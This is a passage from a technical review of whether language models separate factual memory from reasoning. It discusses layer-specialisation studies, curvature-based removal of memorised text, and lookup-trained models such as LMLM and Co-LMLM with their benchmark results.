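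The residual connection is a plausible explanation, because an edit at almost any layer can add enough to the hidden state to outweigh the old answer without changing the weights that produced it. A successful edit at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact, though causal tracing is still good evidence about which hidden states carry the fact during a forward pass. Knowledge neurons call for the same caution, since amplifying or suppressing them may change an answer even if other parts of the model also hold the fact.

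### Signs of a division between layers

A popular account assigns knowledge to the lower layers and reasoning to the higher ones. Yang and colleagues argue for it using 15 models. They define knowledge and reasoning by whether a model answers at once or thinks first. The model had to output a single letter in the fast condition, while a long prompt in the slow condition told it to analyse, reflect and revise before giving a solution.

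The benefit of thinking depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, thinking added 19.0 percentage points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but subtracted 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. Thinking can also turn right answers into wrong ones. It corrected the smallest Qwen model's answers on 13.8% of questions but made right answers wrong on 17.7%.

These figures describe tasks, while the claim about layers depends on a separate comparison of each layer's activity in the fast and slow conditions, made in only two models, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 8B. Activity was similar in the lower layers but diverged in the higher ones. Yang and colleagues infer that the lower layers retrieve knowledge in both conditions and that reasoning happens higher up. But the two prompts also ask for different outputs, and layers near the output would have to diverge if one run is about to produce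 "B" and the other the opening of an essay. No one disabled the upper layers to see whether reasoning failed. Yang and colleagues repeat the claim in the version published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

Wang and colleagues show how easily such patterns can mislead. They ran questions from 24 benchmarks through Qwen2.5 7B and measured, among other things, how many numbers in the hidden state were close to zero. The benchmarks differed clearly in the lower layers. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, so that all inputs ended the same way, much of the difference disappeared and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. With or without the added word, they found no significant difference between the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

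Another of their tests did find a contrast. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the hidden state just before the model answered. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe beat a strategy of always guessing the commonest option by these margins:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Probe's best margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
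| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points |

For Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B, the probe did barely better than guessing on the two reasoning benchmarks. The difference between the two kinds of task remained when the researchers swapped the prompt templates between them. In Qwen, however, the probe's scores on BioMixQA and LogiQA are only four points apart, so the difference depends largely on SciQ.

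The probe shows whether an answer is available before the model writes anything. A model can often recall a scientific term in one pass but may need written steps to solve a word problem. The probe would then give different results for the two tasks even if they used the same weights. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

### Does reasoning have a direction of its own?

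Some researchers look for the division in the hidden state rather than the layers. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction separates prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for memory. A later training method, DiRL, uses such a direction as a fixed reference point during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

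In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays the same in Qwen3-0.6B, a model whose hidden state has 1,024 numbers. Nabi averaged the hidden states for 200 mathematics problems, did the same for 200 trivia questions of similar length, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. At the best layer, a new prompt's position along this direction identified its type 99.75% of the time, as often as a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers.

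A classifier that only counted the words in the prompt scored 96.0%, which makes this result less impressive. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction could be tracking the subject of the prompt rather than how the model solves it.

Nabi then repeated the procedure on a publicly released version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.453 across the layers and fell to 0.17 in one middle layer. An engineer who labelled a direction "reasoning" in one version of a model would therefore have to find it again after further training. Nabi didn't test how altering these directions changes the model's output,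 so it is unknown whether either version uses its direction to reason.

### Removing the weights behind memorised text

Merullo and colleagues changed the weights themselves in a model called OLMo-2. Their method uses the curvature of the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors. The loss has high curvature in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes it rise steeply.

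A passage that the model has memorised word for word has very high curvature in a few directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions ruins the recitation. The directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on stay curved. Low average curvature is therefore a possible sign of weights that serve only particular memorised items.

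To estimate the curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each FFN matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. These give two tables of correlations, $A$ for the inputs and $G$ for the gradients. If $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of $G$, the matrix splits into simple components:

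$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

In two of the three FFN matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They compared the result with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off.

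| | Original model | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text (lower is better) | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The quotations are the more informative test because Balanced Subnet had not trained on them. The curvature edit suppressed most of the quotations. It split the weights without using any memorised text, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit.

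The same edit left logical reasoning and open-book answers almost intact, but closed-book answers lost roughly a fifth of their accuracy (see the earlier table of retained abilities). This is the best evidence so far that recall and inference are not completely mixed, because if they used exactly the same weights, no edit could damage recall without also damaging inference.

But the weights did not divide into facts and everything else. The edited model kept most of its closed-book accuracy, and how much it lost depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy on the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. On the least frequent, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original level. Common facts may therefore rely on the same widely used weights as general language skills, while rare facts depend on more specialized ones.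 Arithmetic also suffered. The model's score on a set of hard mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, but it did as well as before on computer science questions from the same examination.

Another possible explanation is that recalling a rare fact is more delicate than logical reasoning, so almost any damage to the model would disrupt it first. This would be much less likely if a different edit harmed logical reasoning but left recall intact. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about why some tasks are more sensitive than others. They also warn that further training may bring back suppressed text, so the edit may hide memories without erasing them.

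### Feed-forward networks also affect how a model uses a document

If FFNs only stored facts, they should matter little when the answer is already in the prompt. *More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) tested this on four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to find a piece of information in a long text. In the literal version, the question used the same words as the passage containing the answer. In the semantic version, it used different words, so the model had to connect the question and the passage by meaning.

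Yang multiplied the output of one FFN at a time by a factor between 0 and 2, where 0 removes it and 1 leaves the model unchanged, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer over its best competitor. Removing some FFNs made the model worse, but removing others made it better. In the three models that Yang studied most closely, the last FFN always interfered, and the models gave the correct answer more reliably without it.

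The effects also changed with the task. Yang classified each layer by whether removing or doubling its FFN helped or hurt, and 60 of the 100 layers changed category between literal and semantic questions. Twenty layers met a stricter standard, that weakening the FFN clearly helped on one kind of question and clearly hurt on the other. In one of them, layer 15 of Qwen2.5 7B, weakening the FFN made the model worse at matching words and better at matching meanings.

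The direction of an FFN's output predicted whether it helped or hindered, but the size did not. Yang calculated whether each output pushed the hidden state towards the correct answer or away from it, and the result agreed with the experiment in 52 of the 53 cases where an FFN consistently helped or consistently hindered. In a follow-up with questions about real documents, Yang picked three hindering layers using one set of questions and halved their output on another set. The models' preference for the right answer rose by an average of 3.01 points, compared with 0.13 when the layers were chosen at random.

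This complicates designs that assign memory to the FFNs and reasoning to attention, as *Intern-S2-Mobius* does. An FFN changes the hidden state that later attention layers read, so it affects which part of a document they select. Engineers who replaced FFNs with a knowledge store would need the store to guide that selection too, or would need to keep enough ordinary FFNs to do so. Yang recommends testing both whether a replacement returns the right content and how it affects retrieval. The experiments cover only retrieval from long texts, so they don't show how FFNs contribute to a proof or a calculation.

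### What the training documents add

Facts and procedures might share weights and still come from different training documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated which documents influenced a model's answers. A document's influence is how much less likely an answer would have been if the model had never trained on it. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every document, so the researchers approximated it from gradients. They tested the approximation on a smaller scale by removing the documents it ranked highest from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

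Individual documents influenced factual answers more than mathematical ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer, and the difference was greater in the larger, 35-billion-parameter model. That model's top 500 documents contained the answer for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Absence from the training data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found documents that contained at least one of the steps but had little influence on the model. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, appeared among the most influential ten times as often as chance would predict.

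The finding that factual answers rely on particular documents fits the curvature results, where rare facts depended on narrowly used weights. But it doesn't show that models store facts and procedures in different places. Ruis and colleagues treated attention as fixed to make the calculation feasible, and measured influence only through the FFN weights. Documents that demonstrate a procedure were still influential by this measure, which suggests that the FFNs learn procedures as well as facts. The researchers also sampled only a small part of the training data. They think it unlikely that the models copied their mathematical answers from rare documents outside the sample, but they can't rule it out.

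### What partial specialisation means for the three complaints

Ordinary models therefore separate facts from inference only partly. Recalling rare facts depends on some weights that aren't needed for logical reasoning, but common facts, arithmetic and the use of documents don't fit this division. Guo and Chen's claim that changing either recall or reasoning disturbs the other holds for arithmetic but is too strong as a general rule.

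Partial specialisation does little to explain a single wrong answer. An engineer may know that a group of components matters more for recall on average and still be unable to say why the model got Mary Shelley's birth year wrong. Tracing methods can follow some individual answers through a model, but they take a lot of work. Ordinary models would still be hard to interpret even if the division between layers were much cleaner, because weights that specialise in facts have no entries to read.

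Mixing facts with inference makes updates to a model hard to verify, but they are still possible. ROME changes individual facts in an ordinary model without retraining it. But if an edit works equally well at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, its success can't show that the old fact has gone. Edits to weights can also have side effects on other answers. Partial specialisation doesn't solve this, since nobody can yet list the weights that hold a given fact.

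The evidence on scaling is more favourable to separation. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy without thinking rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from thinking rose by only 5.4. Wang and colleagues also found that knowledge scores increased with size more consistently than reasoning scores across 16 models. If much of what a larger model gains is knowledge, storing that knowledge more efficiently could save a good deal of computation.

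Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because larger models also differ in training. In Yang and colleagues' figures, a model that already answers 79.5% of questions correctly without thinking first also has little room to improve by thinking. Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility that a smaller model could specialise in reasoning, but they didn't train one.

All these experiments examine models whose training never rewarded keeping facts and inference apart. Any separation in them arose by itself, and training for it might produce more. Cheng and colleagues removed Engram, a memory built into their model from the start, which tests this possibility more directly than any search for a boundary in an ordinary model.

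## Can a model be trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Like models with Engram, limited memory language models train with a separate store from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first design, LMLM. In July 2026 Feldman and colleagues, largely the same Cornell team, presented Co-LMLM, which searches its store differently. Both designs insert lookups into the training text, which trains the model to request a fact where an ordinary model would have to recall it.

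### One sentence about Napoleon

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, an annotator model inserts a lookup in front of the date. The lookup contains an entity (Napoleon), a relation (Birth Date) and the value that the database should return (August 15, 1769). These three items also become a database entry. The original wording stays in place, so the date appears twice, first as the value returned by the database and then as part of the sentence.

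The annotator had to be cheap enough to run on the whole training corpus. OpenAI's GPT-4o first annotated a small set of passages. It could see each passage in full, so it sometimes inserted lookups that a model reading from left to right would have no basis for making. The researchers briefly trained a second model on these annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that this model predicted worst. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, on the cleaned set and ran it over about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

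The language model learns to predict the annotated text one token at a time, as usual, but its loss skips some of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for tokens in the returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. Training never adjusts the weights to make a token with $m_t = 0$ more likely.

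| Part of the annotated sentence | Role | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Original text | Yes |
| Opening marker, "Napoleon", separator, "Birth Date" | The request | Yes |
| Marker that calls the database | End of the request | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Returned value | No |
| Closing marker | End of the lookup | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Original text | Yes |

The second date does count, but the model can predict it by copying the date it has just read, so memorising the date helps little.

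For example, the trained model might write "Napoleon was born on" and then a request. At the marker that calls the database, a search program turns the request into a vector and looks for the entry whose vector is most similar, so a request for "Birthday" can still find "Birth Date". The program inserts that entry's value and the model continues writing. If no entry reaches a similarity of 0.6, the program inserts "unknown" instead, which the model never learned to handle.

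### Accuracy on rare facts

Zhao and colleagues trained LMLMs in four sizes, and for each size they trained an ordinary model on the same Wikipedia text without lookups. They used three tests of factual knowledge. FactScore measures the percentage of individual claims in model-written biographies that a reference source supports. PopQA contains questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. In T-REx, the model completes statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the answer is "actor".

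| Model | FactScore | PopQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 22.7 | 52.0 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 29.2 | 60.5 |

The LMLM came close to a model about 18 times its size on two tests and did far better on PopQA, which has the rarest facts. Another experiment suggests that this is because some facts benefit much more from lookups than others. The researchers ranked facts by how much harder they were for an ordinary model to predict than for one with lookups. For a 176-million-parameter model, moving the half with the largest differences into the database raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1. Moving the other half as well raised it only to 30.6. Some lookups in that second half were close to useless, such as one for the prefecture of Kagoshima District, Kagoshima.

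The tests made lookups easier than they would be in normal use. For FactScore, the researchers raised the probability of the markers that start and complete a lookup. For T-REx, they forced a lookup at the blank, and for PopQA, they had GPT-4 turn the questions into sentences to complete. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well the model uses the database with some help than of whether it would consult the database at the right times.

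Feldman and colleagues later rebuilt LMLM with better annotations and twice as much usable text, but their 360-million-parameter version scored only 26.6 on PopQA and 22.9 on FactScore. They explain that the original tests searched only part of the database, to save computation, while theirs searched all of it. They also used different prompts and asked the PopQA questions directly, so it isn't clear how much each change affected the scores. Still, the original score of 50.8 on PopQA looks like a result obtained under favourable conditions.

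The request format is a likely weakness. The database has 8.5 million relation names for 9.5 million entities because the annotator could invent a label for each fact, so a model has to guess a label close to the stored one. In a sample biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model requested his "Manager Under Whom Became Regular Player". The database returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono" instead. In a note titled *Updates*, Artzi (2026), a senior researcher on both projects, calls the first version "brittle" and says it had serious problems with scaling and with what it could express.

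### Searching with a hidden state

When Co-LMLM reaches Napoleon's birth date, it produces a single marker instead of writing out a request, and its hidden state at that marker serves as the query. The store pairs vectors with short pieces of text, such as "August 15, 1769" or "American silent comedy film", so facts no longer have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The search returns the text whose vector best matches the query, and the model restates it in the sentence. If the best match has a similarity below 0.7, the model continues without a lookup.

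Annotation again starts with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked facts in 60,000 documents, and the researchers then trained two smaller models to continue the work, one to mark facts and the other to write a question that each fact answers. They told Gemini to mark what someone might type into a search engine and to leave out common knowledge. The date of the Battle of Gettysburg therefore goes into the store, while the fact that Paris is the capital of France stays in the weights.

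The questions teach the model to produce useful queries. During training, a contrastive loss moves the query vector for Napoleon's birth date closer to the vector for "When was Napoleon born?" and away from the vectors for other questions. The standard form of this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(h, k^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(h, k_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $h$ is the query, $k^{+}$ the matching vector, $k_j$ each of the candidates including the match, and $s$ their similarity. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from near misses. Feldman and colleagues use 0.07. At that setting, a correct match with similarity 0.8 gets about 17 times the weight of a wrong one with similarity 0.6. They multiply the contrastive loss by 0.25 and add it to the usual loss for predicting text.

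To test whether the vector itself made a difference, they trained another model on the same annotations to write its queries in words. That model scored 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with short answers, while Co-LMLM scored 21.7. It also took 28.6 milliseconds to form a query, compared with 2.2 for Co-LMLM, mainly because it had to generate about 13 tokens first.

The next table compares Co-LMLM with an ordinary model, both with and without RAG. Both models have 360 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. TriviaQA covers general trivia.

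| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM also raised FactScore from 11.9 to 33.3. The store in these tests held about 240 million entries, all from Wikipedia. Feldman and colleagues also built a store of 2.2 billion entries by adding FineWeb-Edu, but used it only to measure perplexity. The larger store greatly improved predictions on web pages, where the Wikipedia store did poorly, and made almost no difference on Simple English Wikipedia. The search therefore still worked with nine times as many entries, although this doesn't show that the larger store would help the model answer more questions.

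### Comparison with retrieved documents

Co-LMLM scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, level with GPT-4o mini on the public leaderboard and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. But the large models answered closed-book, while Co-LMLM could search Wikipedia. Comparing Co-LMLM with RAG gives a better idea of what separation adds. Simple document search raised the ordinary 360-million-parameter model's score from 1.3 to 15.3, so most of the improvement over closed-book answering is available without changing how the model is trained. Co-LMLM scored 6.4 points higher than RAG.

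RAG does better on TriviaQA and far better on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a 355-million-parameter LMLM, which beat a same-sized GPT-2 model with RAG on PopQA (52.0 to 37.5) and FactScore (23.9 to 20.1) but lost on T-REx (58.7 to 75.8). They attribute the T-REx result to the test, because its statements come from Wikipedia and a search can often find the exact sentence. That doesn't explain the TriviaQA result, where a passage may help by supplying several related facts.

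Both comparisons used basic RAG systems that searched by keyword and gave four 100-word passages to small models with no special training in using documents. Feldman and colleagues also drew the passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A better search might close the gap on rare subjects, and Zhao and colleagues expect RAG to improve with larger models that follow instructions well.

Neither comparison shows whether Co-LMLM benefits from memorising less. Its advantage over RAG could instead come from its search method, which was trained specifically for the task. Testing whether memorising less helps would require a model that has the same lookups but also trains on the returned values. Feldman and colleagues regard Co-LMLM and RAG as complementary. The last row of the table supports this for SimpleQA Verified, where combining them scored 6.1 points above Co-LMLM alone, but adding RAG made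 little difference on PopQA.

### Facts that remain in the weights

Leakage occurs when the reasoning core also holds facts meant only for the store. Both teams measured it by switching off the store and repeating the tests. The table compares the results with those of ordinary models trained on the same data.

| Model | T-REx, ordinary | T-REx, store off | FactScore, ordinary | FactScore, store off |
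|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 124 million | 41.2 | 32.0 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| LMLM, 176 million | 46.3 | 34.9 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| LMLM, 355 million | 44.9 | 36.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 52.0 | 38.5 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
| Co-LMLM, 135 million | 38.2 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 18.0 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million | 46.3 | 27.4 | 10.0 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, with web pages | 50.5 | 33.3 | 11.9 | 16.2 |

Without their databases, the LMLMs still reached 74–81% of the ordinary models' scores on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues conclude from these experiments that LMLM retrieves factual answers instead of memorising them. This conclusion is too strong, and they acknowledge elsewhere that some knowledge remains in the model. The large drop when the database is turned off shows that the model relies on it, but only the comparison with an ordinary model can show how much knowledge the weights still hold.

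Co-LMLM did better, scoring 57–66% of what the ordinary models scored on T-REx. On TriviaQA, the version trained on web pages scored 9.2 without its store, about half the ordinary model's 18.6. PopQA and SimpleQA Verified are weak tests of leakage, because ordinary models of this size answer so few of the questions correctly that there is hardly any knowledge to remove.

Some of the remaining accuracy has causes other than leakage. A model can guess that someone described as "an Indian" is an actor without knowing anything about Jaideep Sahni, and Co-LMLM is designed to keep common knowledge in its weights. The annotators also miss some facts, which the model then learns from the text. Testing the model on people who never appeared in its training data would give an estimate of how often it can guess correctly.

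Unexpectedly, every Co-LMLM model without its store scored higher on FactScore than its ordinary counterpart, and so did two of the four LMLMs. These models probably hadn't memorised more facts, since they did worse on T-REx. FactScore is a poor measure of leakage because it measures the share of claims that are true, and a model can raise that share by making safer claims. For example, "She was an American politician" is more likely to be right than an exact date of birth. Models trained with lookups may write vaguer biographies when they have nothing to look up, but this explanation is untested.

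Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence from fine-tuning models on facts about invented people. An ordinary model's loss on the values fell quickly during training, which indicates memorisation. When the returned values were excluded from the loss, the model's error on them stayed high throughout. Excluding them therefore prevents memorisation when the annotations are complete and the facts are new. Wikipedia meets neither condition, because it repeats the same facts in many articles and the annotator will miss some instances.

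### Deleting invented authors

The invented people come from TOFU, a test of whether a model can forget selected facts. It has 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. A model first learns about all of them and then has to forget 5%, or ten authors, without losing its other abilities. TOFU compares the model's answers about those ten with the answers of a model that never learned about them. A p-value above 0.05 means that the statistical test found no significant difference.

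Deleting the ten authors' entries makes LMLM forget the facts about them, with no further training. Other methods adjust the weights to suppress the facts. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B after Zhao and colleagues had taught it to use lookups. Utility measures how well the model retains the answers it should keep.

| Method | Utility | p-value for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.60 | below 0.000001 |
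| Model that never learned the ten authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO, which retrains the weights | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | below 0.000001 |
| LMLM, which deletes the entries | 0.55 | 0.31 |

NPO also passed the forgetting test but lost much more utility. The 382-million-parameter LMLM had a p-value of 0.70. Its utility of 0.43 was lower than NPO's, but it started from a smaller model. The utility comparison is also inexact, because two of the three parts of the utility score use probabilities that the researchers calculated differently for models with lookups.

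Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM by adding the fictional authors to its Wikipedia store and then deleting ten of them. The p-value again exceeded 0.05, and Co-LMLM lost no utility. NPO, by contrast, made an ordinary model of the same size worse at questions it should still have been able to answer.

TOFU is an easy case for these designs. The writers in its questions are fictional, so the model can't have already learned about them, and the database covers every fact in the test. Deleting a real person's entry doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer produce the fact, since it may have been trained on a sentence that the annotator missed. A p-value above 0.05 shows only that 200 questions weren't enough to tell the models apart, not that they behave identically.

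### Failures of timing and search

Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 44 of them, the model didn't retrieve the answer, either because it searched at the right moment but didn't find the right entry (32 errors) or because it never searched for the relevant fact (12). In the other, it retrieved the answer but didn't use it.

The model made a timing error when asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*. It looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. When the researchers forced a lookup straight after the question, the model found the right name. Across all of PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong, raising the score from 50.6 to 53.3. The score on SimpleQA Verified rose more, from 21.7 to 27.6. Better timing would therefore help, but always forcing a lookup also introduces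 errors.

Search errors are more varied. When asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and then facts about a photographic magazine. When asked for the author of *Rage*, it answered Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but PopQA's expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books are called *Rage*, so the error came from an ambiguous question. Some answers may also be missing from the store, which the researchers couldn't always check.

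Zhao and colleagues examined 50 of their model's lookups on T-REx and found that 64% matched exactly. In 18%, the statement gave too little context to show what to look up, and in 10%, the database had no suitable entry. The rest involved ambiguous names or several possible matches. They propose using reinforcement learning to teach the model to check what it retrieves and try again.

### Small models and strong annotators

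The largest model either team trained from scratch has 382 million parameters. Both teams tested general ability with five multiple-choice benchmarks covering common sense, everyday situations and elementary science. The 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8% and its ordinary counterpart 37.7%, where guessing would give 30.7%. Co-LMLM scored 55.1% against its counterpart's 55.0% when the training data included web pages, and 40.6% against 41.8% when it didn't. These results suggest that lookups do little harm to language understanding. They can't show whether the core reasons better with fewer facts to store, because none of the benchmarks requires long chains of inference and models this small would probably fail ones that did.

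The comparisons with ordinary models match the number of parameters but not the computation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that lookups lengthen the training text and increase training computation by 72%. Annotating the corpus takes another 1.5 times the computation needed to train the ordinary model, so the total is about 3.2 times that of ordinary training. Generating each token also takes 2.2 times as long, although the team hasn't yet optimised this.

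An ordinary model could use that extra computation for more training, but this probably wouldn't be enough for the rarest facts. SmolLM2, an existing 360-million-parameter model, was trained on over 40 times as much text as Co-LMLM but scored only 1.4 on SimpleQA Verified. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 2.1, although it beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA by 45.1 to 36.9. Feldman and colleagues include these models only for context, since the training data differs. The results fit the earlier finding that lookups help most with facts that rarely appear in an ordinary model's training data.

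Parameter counts also leave out the store. The released version of Co-LMLM, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, comes with a separate search index. With Feldman and colleagues' compression, the vectors for 240 million entries would take up about 58 gigabytes, while the model needs less than one. Disk space and ordinary memory are much cheaper than the graphics processors that run the model, so this may be a good trade, but the whole system is much larger than an ordinary 360-million-parameter model.

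Most of the factual tests cover the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia, such as names, dates and professions. Zhao and colleagues don't yet know how to store knowledge that doesn't fit an entity and a relation. Co-LMLM's free text removes that restriction, but its annotators still look for short answers to search queries, which leaves out explanations, procedures and arguments. Feldman and colleagues also note that fine-tuning Co-LMLM may require adapting its index. The index contains vectors that match the model's queries at the end of pre-training, and fine-tuning changes the hidden states that produce those queries. Artzi reported in July 2026 that the team was looking for the computing power to train a larger version.

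## Does a separate store make a model's answers easier to explain?

When LMLM needs Napoleon's birth date, its request and the database's reply both appear in the text, where anyone can read them. An ordinary model leaves no such record. But a record of lookups settles only some of the questions an engineer might ask about a wrong answer. If a model gives Mary Shelley's birth year as 1798, the engineer might want to:

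1. read what the store holds about her;
2. see which entry the model fetched for this answer;
3. find out whether that entry caused the answer, or whether the model would have written 1798 without it;
4. tell whether the model lacked the right fact, or had it and reasoned badly.

A separate store is not necessarily readable. Cheng and colleagues can plot how strongly Engram's table affects each token, but the table's entries are only vectors of learned numbers.

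Three other projects made interpretability a main aim. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *ExplicitLM*, store knowledge as short pieces of text that every layer can fetch. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, remove the context from the FFNs' input so that each FFN responds to a single token. *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* has no store and labels the steps of the written answer instead.

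| Design | Readable contents | Visible fetch | Evidence that the fetched item caused the answer | Evidence on why answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Yes | Yes | Varies with the question and wording | Needs extra tests |
| LMLM, Co-LMLM | Yes | Yes | On average, from switching the store off | Small samples checked by hand |
| ExplicitLM | Yes for a fifth of entries, unclear for the rest | Yes | Small gains from inserting the right entry | Fetch rates for right and wrong answers |
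| Engram | No | Address only | On average, from ablation | None |
| MemoryLLM | No | Token only | On average, from weakening the memory | None |
| Labelled steps | No store | Only what the model writes | None | Another model's judgement |

### A memory bank made of text

ExplicitLM's memory bank has one million entries. Each is a sequence of 16 token numbers, which the tokenizer can turn back into text. All layers share the bank, as Guo and Chen wanted, and each layer fetches one entry at a time.

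Comparing a query with a million keys in every layer would be slow, so Yu and colleagues build each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves make a million combinations, but the model has to compare its query with only 2,000 half-keys to find the 16 most promising entries. It then chooses one of them by similarity. Choosing a single entry would normally block the training signal, so they use Gumbel-Softmax, which fetches one entry but adjusts the model as if it had blended all 16.

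Only 200,000 entries hold facts that the researchers wrote in advance, using Wikipedia. Training fills the other 800,000 with whatever helps the model, which the researchers expect to be grammar and word associations. The tokenizer can turn any 16 token numbers into text, but that text may not make sense. The experiments don't test whether people can understand the learned entries.

The researchers drew the test questions from the prewritten facts, which they kept out of the training data. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, ExplicitLM completed 80.9% of facts correctly, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary Transformer. When asked to name the relation between two entities, the models scored 92.7% and 91.9%. Only ExplicitLM had access to the test facts, through its bank, so the results show that it can use the bank but not that a bank works better than storing facts in weights. The fact-completion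 task may also be flawed, because with 10,000 examples the ordinary model scored 7.9%, well below the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

For the relation task, the researchers also recorded whether any layer had fetched a relevant entry. At least one layer had done so for 71% of the correct answers and 23% of the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that successful fetching directly contributes to performance, but some questions might be easier both to answer and to match with an entry. The same figures imply that the model answered about 83% of questions correctly when it fetched nothing relevant. It could often guess the relation, since a person and a city suggest a birthplace. So an engineer who sees a relevant entry beside a correct answer can't assume that the model needed it.

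In their other experiment, the researchers replaced the top candidate in two layers with the entry most relevant to the correct answer, which raised accuracy by 2.1 points on average. After the most training, the model still got 19% of the fact completions wrong with the right entry in place. Those errors can't be due to a missing fact, so this kind of substitution can separate failures to retrieve an entry from failures to use it. The researchers didn't insert a false entry to see whether the answer would change to match it, which would have been a stronger test of what the model relies on.

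### FFNs that see one token at a time

An ordinary FFN receives a hidden state that already mixes information from many tokens, which makes it hard to say what the FFN is responding to. Jaiswal and colleagues, a team at Apple, give every FFN the embedding of the current token instead:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(x^{0}).$$

Here $x^{0}$ is the token's vector before the first layer. Attention still uses the full hidden state. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each FFN has only that many possible inputs, and engineers can compute all its outputs in advance and store them in a table.

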